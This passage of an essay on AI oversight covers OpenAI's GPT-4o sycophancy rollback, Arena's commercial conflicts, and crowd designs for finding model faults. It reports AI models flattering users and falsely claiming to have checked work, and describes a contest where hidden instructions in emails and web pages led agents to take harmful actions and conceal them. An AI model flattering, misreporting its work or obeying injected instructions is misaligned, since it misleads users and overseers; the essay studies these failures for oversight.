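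The people who tried the update probably did like it, so the approval data may well have been accurate. The mistake was to treat their approval as sufficient reason to release it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the testers had some of the relevant knowledge but not the power to stop the launch, while the people with that power trusted evidence that could not reveal the problem.

This case does not establish that experts' impressions should always outweigh users' ratings. OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If this was common, discounting a vague warning was less careless than it looks in hindsight. User feedback was also among the signals the company monitored over the weekend, so users may have helped expose the problem as well as cause it, though OpenAI does not say how much each signal influenced its decision.

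OpenAI changed its proposed remedies within a few days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account published on April 29, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several default personalities. Willison (2025) criticised that post as "relatively thin" and compared the longer one of May 2 to a good report on a technical outage.

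The May post dealt more directly with authority. In it, OpenAI committed to treating problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight and invite volunteers to try some models early. Letting staff overrule user approval is closer to oversight than tracking long-term satisfaction, which is a better measure of approval but still only measures approval. However, OpenAI set these commitments for itself and could drop them.

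### Selling evaluations to the companies in the ranking

Anyone who bases a release decision on a leaderboard also needs to trust the organisation behind it, and Arena earns money from companies it ranks. In September 2025, it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service for AI developers and other businesses. Customers receive analyses of visitors' feedback on an agreed schedule, along with samples of that feedback so they can check the results.

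The service's annualised sales, meaning recent sales projected over a full year, were over $30 million in January, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). They passed $100 million in June 2026, according to Arena's *$100M in eight months*. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) notes that this income depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring. A company can therefore stop paying quickly if it stops ordering evaluations.

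In March 2026, *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, a TechCrunch podcast episode with two of Arena's founders, raised the question of whether Arena has a conflict of interest because it takes money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It has at least a potential one. Few companies build leading models, so losing any of them as a customer would probably hurt Arena. The conflict mainly concerns the public ranking, because every customer wants to place high. In private evaluations, a developer has good reason to want accurate results, even bad ones, because a flattering report would not help it improve its model.

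LMArena promised that its paid service would not affect the leaderboard, that the ranking would stay free and that it would assess every public model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". Under Arena's current policy, a company cannot stop the test of a model it has released, and Arena publishes the score when the test is complete. At least 20% of battles must be between publicly available models. The ranking code is public, but outsiders can see only a fraction of the votes, so they can check the method more easily than the published scores.

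Arena also has a commercial reason to be fair. When it became a company in 2025, LMArena described neutrality and the community's trust as "essential to the success of our business", and a ranking that people knew was for sale would be worth little. Singh and colleagues criticized Arena's treatment of small developers, but their findings do not settle whether payment affects how Arena treats developers, because their data end in April 2025, five months before the paid service began.

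These safeguards mostly protect companies from Arena favouring a competitor. They do less to counter interests that all the large customers share, such as keeping private test results unpublished. Arena has nevertheless published measures that can embarrass its customers, including the factuality ranking and the Alignment Index, and publishing them is some evidence of its independence.

Companies in other fields also pay their examiners, but under outside rules. Listed companies pay the accountants who audit them. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect audit firms. Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their debt, a practice heavily criticized when highly rated mortgage securities failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Arena sells advice to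 the companies it ranks and has no comparable inspector. But it doesn't certify that a model is sound, so its conflict of interest matters less unless investors and buyers treat a high rank as a certificate.

The EU's AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act, has powers that no paid evaluator has. Under the amended law on EUR-Lex, it may appoint independent auditors to help it monitor the companies it supervises. It can also enter their premises, copy their records and order them to give access to their AI systems. If it finds a violation, it can order a remedy and impose a fine. These powers give it causal power in Sterz and colleagues' sense, but inspectors will need enough technical knowledge to recognise what they find.

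### Can customers do the overseer's job?

The best reply to these objections is that nobody needs legal power over a company that wants to keep its customers. When a model falls in the ranking, buyers choose another, and the company loses sales and prestige and fixes whatever put people off. LMArena made part of this argument when it launched the paid service, writing that laboratories use its feedback to build more reliable models and developers use it to choose tools. TechCrunch credits the leaderboard with influencing funding, product launches and publicity. This pressure works across borders and does not have to wait until December 2027.

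Arena has also argued that any substantial gain in score must come from substantial improvements to the model. If so, companies that chase a higher rank will make better models, whatever their motives.

Arena compares its votes with democracy, calling voting "the mechanism that allows us to represent people". Unlike an election, however, the votes don't remove the loser, and a developer can keep selling a model for as long as it likes after the model drops in the ranking. The ranking also puts little pressure on the developers of leading models. In September, voters only slightly preferred the first-ranked model to the tenth, so a careful buyer had little reason to switch between them on that basis. Buyers would have more reason to leave a model that fell a hundred points behind.

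Customers can push a company to fix faults that they notice, dislike and can avoid by choosing a rival. If a model refuses harmless requests, ignores half of the instructions or builds games that crash at once, people will vote against it, which gives its maker a good reason to fix it. Many of the faults that make AI products bad are of this kind, and inspectors would waste their time looking for them.

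The pressure is much weaker when the harm comes later or falls on somebody else. A person who asks for a convincing phishing email may be happy with it, and the people it defrauds have no vote. A model that refuses the request will probably lose to one that complies. Buyers also can't punish a fault that all the leading models share, because they have no better model to switch to.

Companies can even benefit commercially from some faults in their models. Arena's argument that higher scores require better models holds only if "better" means more appealing to voters, who may like confident wording, mild flattery and false claims of having checked something. The GPT-4o update was better in this sense when OpenAI released it. A company that removed these faults might lower its own score, and its competitors would have no reason to do the same.

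Purchasing decisions can be better informed than votes. A business that uses a model for months can check the model's work against company records, discover failures that take time to appear, and cancel the contract. But then the customer's own checks hold the developer to account, and the leaderboard has mainly helped the customer decide which models to try.

Damage to a company's reputation can prompt action even faster. OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update four days after the rollout started, and thanked everyone who had "spoken up". That same month, as Willison recorded, users' questions about Llama 4 led LMArena to change its rules. In both cases, people had described the problem in words, which gave the companies something specific to investigate.

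## Ways of using crowds that find faults

The users who complained about GPT-4o's flattery came from the same kind of public that votes on Arena, but they weren't limited to choosing between two answers. This suggests that preference votes are weak mostly because of the task voters are given. Several other projects give crowds a different task, and most of these projects produce something that another person can check.

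### Asking whether a claim is true

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested whether ordinary people could do some of the work of professional fact-checkers. They used 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had picked out because they looked misleading, were spreading widely or dealt with civic or health topics. They had 1,128 Americans from an online labour market each rate the accuracy of 20 articles from only the headline and opening lines, which took about 36 seconds per article. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207 articles.

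The professionals often disagreed. All three chose the same verdict (true, misleading, false or impossible to tell) for only 49% of articles, and their accuracy scores correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. The scores of politically balanced groups of 22 lay people, who also saw the publisher's name, correlated at 0.66 with the professionals' average score.

The crowd probably did slightly worse than one more professional would have, even though it agreed with the fact-checkers' average more closely than they agreed with each other. An average of three people is steadier than any one of them, so a fourth fact-checker whose ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with each of the others' would have a correlation of about 0.72 with their average. The crowd's result is still impressive for people judging from a headline.

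When most of the professionals judged one article true but not another, a crowd of 26 people rated the true one higher 86% of the time. This rose to at least 90% for articles on which all three professionals agreed.

Individual raters were often wrong. The good results came from averaging many judgements of the same article. The jury theorem describes this situation, which never occurs on Arena because each prompt gets a single vote. Ten ratings cost about $0.90. Allen and colleagues could not check how Facebook had chosen the articles, and acknowledge that it might have supplied easy ones. However, the crowd did even better on headlines that researchers had selected.

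The method also works on text written by AI, though less well. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people researched 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini and judged whether each was accurate. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority verdicts 80.6%. An AI fact-checker that could search the web was right 87.7% of the time, which supports Arena's decision to use AI agents for its factuality ranking.

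### Notes that people on both sides accept

On the social network X, volunteers who think a post is misleading can write a Community Note about it. They must cite outside sources, according to *Request a Note* (2025). Other volunteers then rate how helpful the note is. X uses a "bridging" algorithm that looks for support from people who usually disagree, because one political camp could get its notes approved under a simple majority. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) explains that the algorithm infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings.

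Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the core formula. It predicts each rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

X chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. If only one camp likes a note, the last term accounts for most of its support, so its helpfulness score stays low. X publishes a note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40, its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some other checks.

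The penalty works as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. If people rate a note 0.6 points higher than the other terms predict, it needs 18 ratings to reach the threshold. At 0.5 points higher, it needs 36. The penalty helps prevent notes from passing by fluke or through the ratings of a few friends, but many notes never get that many ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had failed only the helpfulness threshold. A third of them would pass if further raters agreed with the earlier ones.

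Notes that do appear are mostly reliable. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that medical professionals examined 205 notes about COVID-19 and judged 97% of them accurate. It adds that notes often rely on the work of professional fact-checkers, so their accuracy is not due to the crowd alone.

Coverage and speed are much worse. X publishes only 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) cites an estimate that a note reduces reposts by 46% over the next 48 hours. Notes that appeared within 12 hours of the post reduced reposts by about half, while those that took more than 47 hours had little effect.

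Wack and colleagues also found that the harder a claim about vaccines seemed to check, the less likely it was to get a public note. They had 382 people judge how hard it would be to check the claims in about 2,250 posts. Wack and colleagues think raters avoid the effort. They tried to rule out other explanations, but the evidence is still a correlation. If they are right, volunteers would also tend to skip an AI model's most plausible mistakes, which are the ones users most need help with.

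The bridging rule may also neglect claims that are plainly true or false but politically contentious, as *Community Notes* (2025) points out. It cannot help if nobody writes a note, and it measures whether people agree that a note is helpful, not whether the note is true.

Even so, other people can check a note. If someone wrote "This leaves out the train fare and the hotel bill" about the expense table, anyone could compare the table with the original list.

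### Contests that reward failures

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail. The security company Gray Swan AI holds public red-teaming contests on Gray Swan Arena, a different site from the leaderboard. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one with $40,000 in prizes. Participants tried to trick AI agents into harmful actions by hiding instructions in material the agents would read, such as emails and web pages.

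A submission counted only if it demonstrated a failure. In most of the 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken a specified harmful action, and an AI judge checked whether the agent's final message concealed the action from the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, and all 13 models failed at least once.

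A pairwise vote would probably miss these failures, because a user who read only the final message would see nothing wrong. They also don't depend on majority opinion. If the record shows that one participant made an agent take a harmful action, it doesn't matter how many others tried and failed.

The results also reached people who could act on them. Gray Swan gave AI companies the successful attacks on their own models and gave the full data to the British and American government institutes that test AI.

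The counts do not measure how often agents fail in normal use. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. A few skilled people also found a large share of the failures. Organisers must describe a failure before anyone can win a prize for it, so a model could resist every attack in the contest and still make mistakes they had not described, such as leaving two expenses out of a table.

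Other contests draw on a wider public. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot for the US standards agency NIST and a Singaporean exercise that looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. Knowing a language and its customs may matter more than technical skill for finding cultural bias. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), successful entries in an earlier Gray Swan contest went into public benchmarks, so companies could test later models against them.

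### Judging with help from an AI

Some faults are too subtle for most people to find unaided, however well they understand the task. To test whether an AI critic could help, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one, so that some of the faults would be known in advance.

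CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors reviewing the code alone, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. On a separate set of naturally occurring bugs, contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT alone.

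OpenAI also had CriticGPT examine answers in ChatGPT's training data that a reviewer had rated "flawless". When it identified a problem, human reviewers agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critic, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. About three quarters of its criticisms were minor or wrong, so somebody still had to check them.

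Later studies found that the kind of help people get matters a great deal. Jain and colleagues had people check the 280 sentences their AI fact-checker was least certain about. People were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time with search results and quotations from web pages. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right but worse where it was wrong, with no clear gain overall.

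The best system used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident, and otherwise the majority verdict of people who had seen the evidence. It was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But in a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

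*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that, on questions where the AI had low confidence, seeing its suggested answers helped people when the AI was right. It gave them no meaningful gain when the AI was wrong, which is when an overseer most needs help.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report a more discouraging result in *Confirmation bias*. They asked 192 participants hard questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The participants could question a model, which they knew was usually right. They reached 71% accuracy, less than the 75% they would have reached by accepting the model's answers.

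Half of the participants also read arguments for both possible answers before questioning the model. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. In a second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in those answers, even when they were wrong.

### Debates between models

In the method called debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than they do picks the winner. Arena's visitors also see two answers, but neither model has read the other's answer or tried to find fault with it.

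In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had human judges answer questions about science-fiction stories that only the debating models could read. The models could quote from the story, and a program marked the quotations that were genuine. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. They were right 78% of the time when a single model argued for an answer that was equally likely to be right or wrong.

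In Khan and colleagues' tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate. This suggests that persuasive skill is less dangerous when an equally skilled opponent can reply. But the human judges in the experiment were 21 people whom the researchers had trained and selected from a group of 30. The researchers also expect debate to work less well without verified quotations, because a model could then invent a story that fits its answer.

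Later experiments used larger groups and different topics. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic.

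Debate raised individual accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while advice from one side did not help (51.3% to 48.8%). Since guessing would give 50%, one person's verdict after a debate was still weak evidence. Voting helped once several people had heard the case against each answer to the same question. When Carro and colleagues combined these people's verdicts, accuracy reached 62.5%, or 65.3% if more confident people counted for more. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy further.

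However, style still influences people who judge debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as padding its argument, adding jargon or reasoning fallaciously. On average, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

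Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models, so the effect of ordinary rhetoric is probably smaller. They also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so two of the stories may have been easier. The two figures average about 52%, hardly better than guessing.

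Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for judges who gave other explanations. The evidence may have helped them, or better judges may have been more likely to cite it. It would be worth testing whether judges do better if they must cite evidence.

### How the designs compare with a vote

The table compares these designs with a plain pairwise vote.

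| Design | Does the task have ground truth? | Do participants see evidence? | Must they name the fault? | Does being right earn a reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise vote | For some prompts, but the vote does not use it | Only what the answers contain | No | No |
| Crowd fact-checking | Yes, though professionals may disagree | Little in the 2021 study, web research in the 2025 one | No | No in the 2021 study, which paid a flat fee |
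| Community Notes | Yes, for claims of fact | Yes, the note's sources | Writers must, raters need not | No money, but some reputation for writers |
| Red-teaming contest | Yes, a test of whether the failure happened | Yes, the agent's response | Yes, by producing it | Yes, prizes |
| Review with an AI critic | Yes, for bugs already known | Yes, the code and the critique | Yes | Contractors get paid to review |
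| AI debate | Yes, in these experiments | Yes, quotations or facts from both sides | No, they choose an answer | Liu and colleagues paid a $0.50 bonus |

Only the red-teaming contest has a clear yes in every column, but crowds can do useful work without meeting every criterion. The participants in the 2021 study saw little evidence, named no faults and earned nothing extra for being right. They did well because the question had a correct answer and many of them judged the same article.

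Financial incentives may matter less than the task evaluators are given. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study earned more for correct verdicts but still accepted many wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues offered some participants a £6 bonus for good questioning and found no significant effect, though the bonus was so hard to earn that nobody received it.

Naming the fault helps mainly because others can then check it, as a reviewer checked the complaints about games in Chi and colleagues' study.

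These designs often take more work than a vote. A company could not give every chatbot answer a 50-minute code review or a three-round debate, so it would have to choose which answers to examine.

### What ordinary votes can add

Votes can help an overseer decide where to use experts' limited time. If visitors rejected both answers to 30% of questions about tax returns, compared with 17% of questions overall, the overseer would have a good reason to send a sample to an accountant. The rejections would not prove that the answers were wrong, since people might just dislike what they heard about their taxes, but they would point to a likely problem.

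The prompts may be even more useful than the votes. The organisers of the Gray Swan contest wrote 41 scenarios, while Arena's visitors submit millions of requests from their own work and lives, including many that no test designer would think of. Arena already uses real conversations for its factuality ranking and its test of dangerous requests. Comparing models is part of what attracts people to the site, so voting helps to produce these prompts even when a test doesn't use the votes.

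Votes can also give an early sign that users dislike a change. If users choose the old version of a model over the new one in 55% of about 1,000 votes, the company can be fairly sure that the preference is real. It could then delay the release and read the conversations to find out whether the new version is less accurate, ruder or just too wordy. The company would still need other tests if users preferred the new version, since users seemed to like the flattering version of GPT-4o.

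Finally, votes remain direct evidence of what people like. Jain and colleagues expect such evidence to matter even if AI becomes better than people at judging answers, because human values keep changing and an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without asking them.
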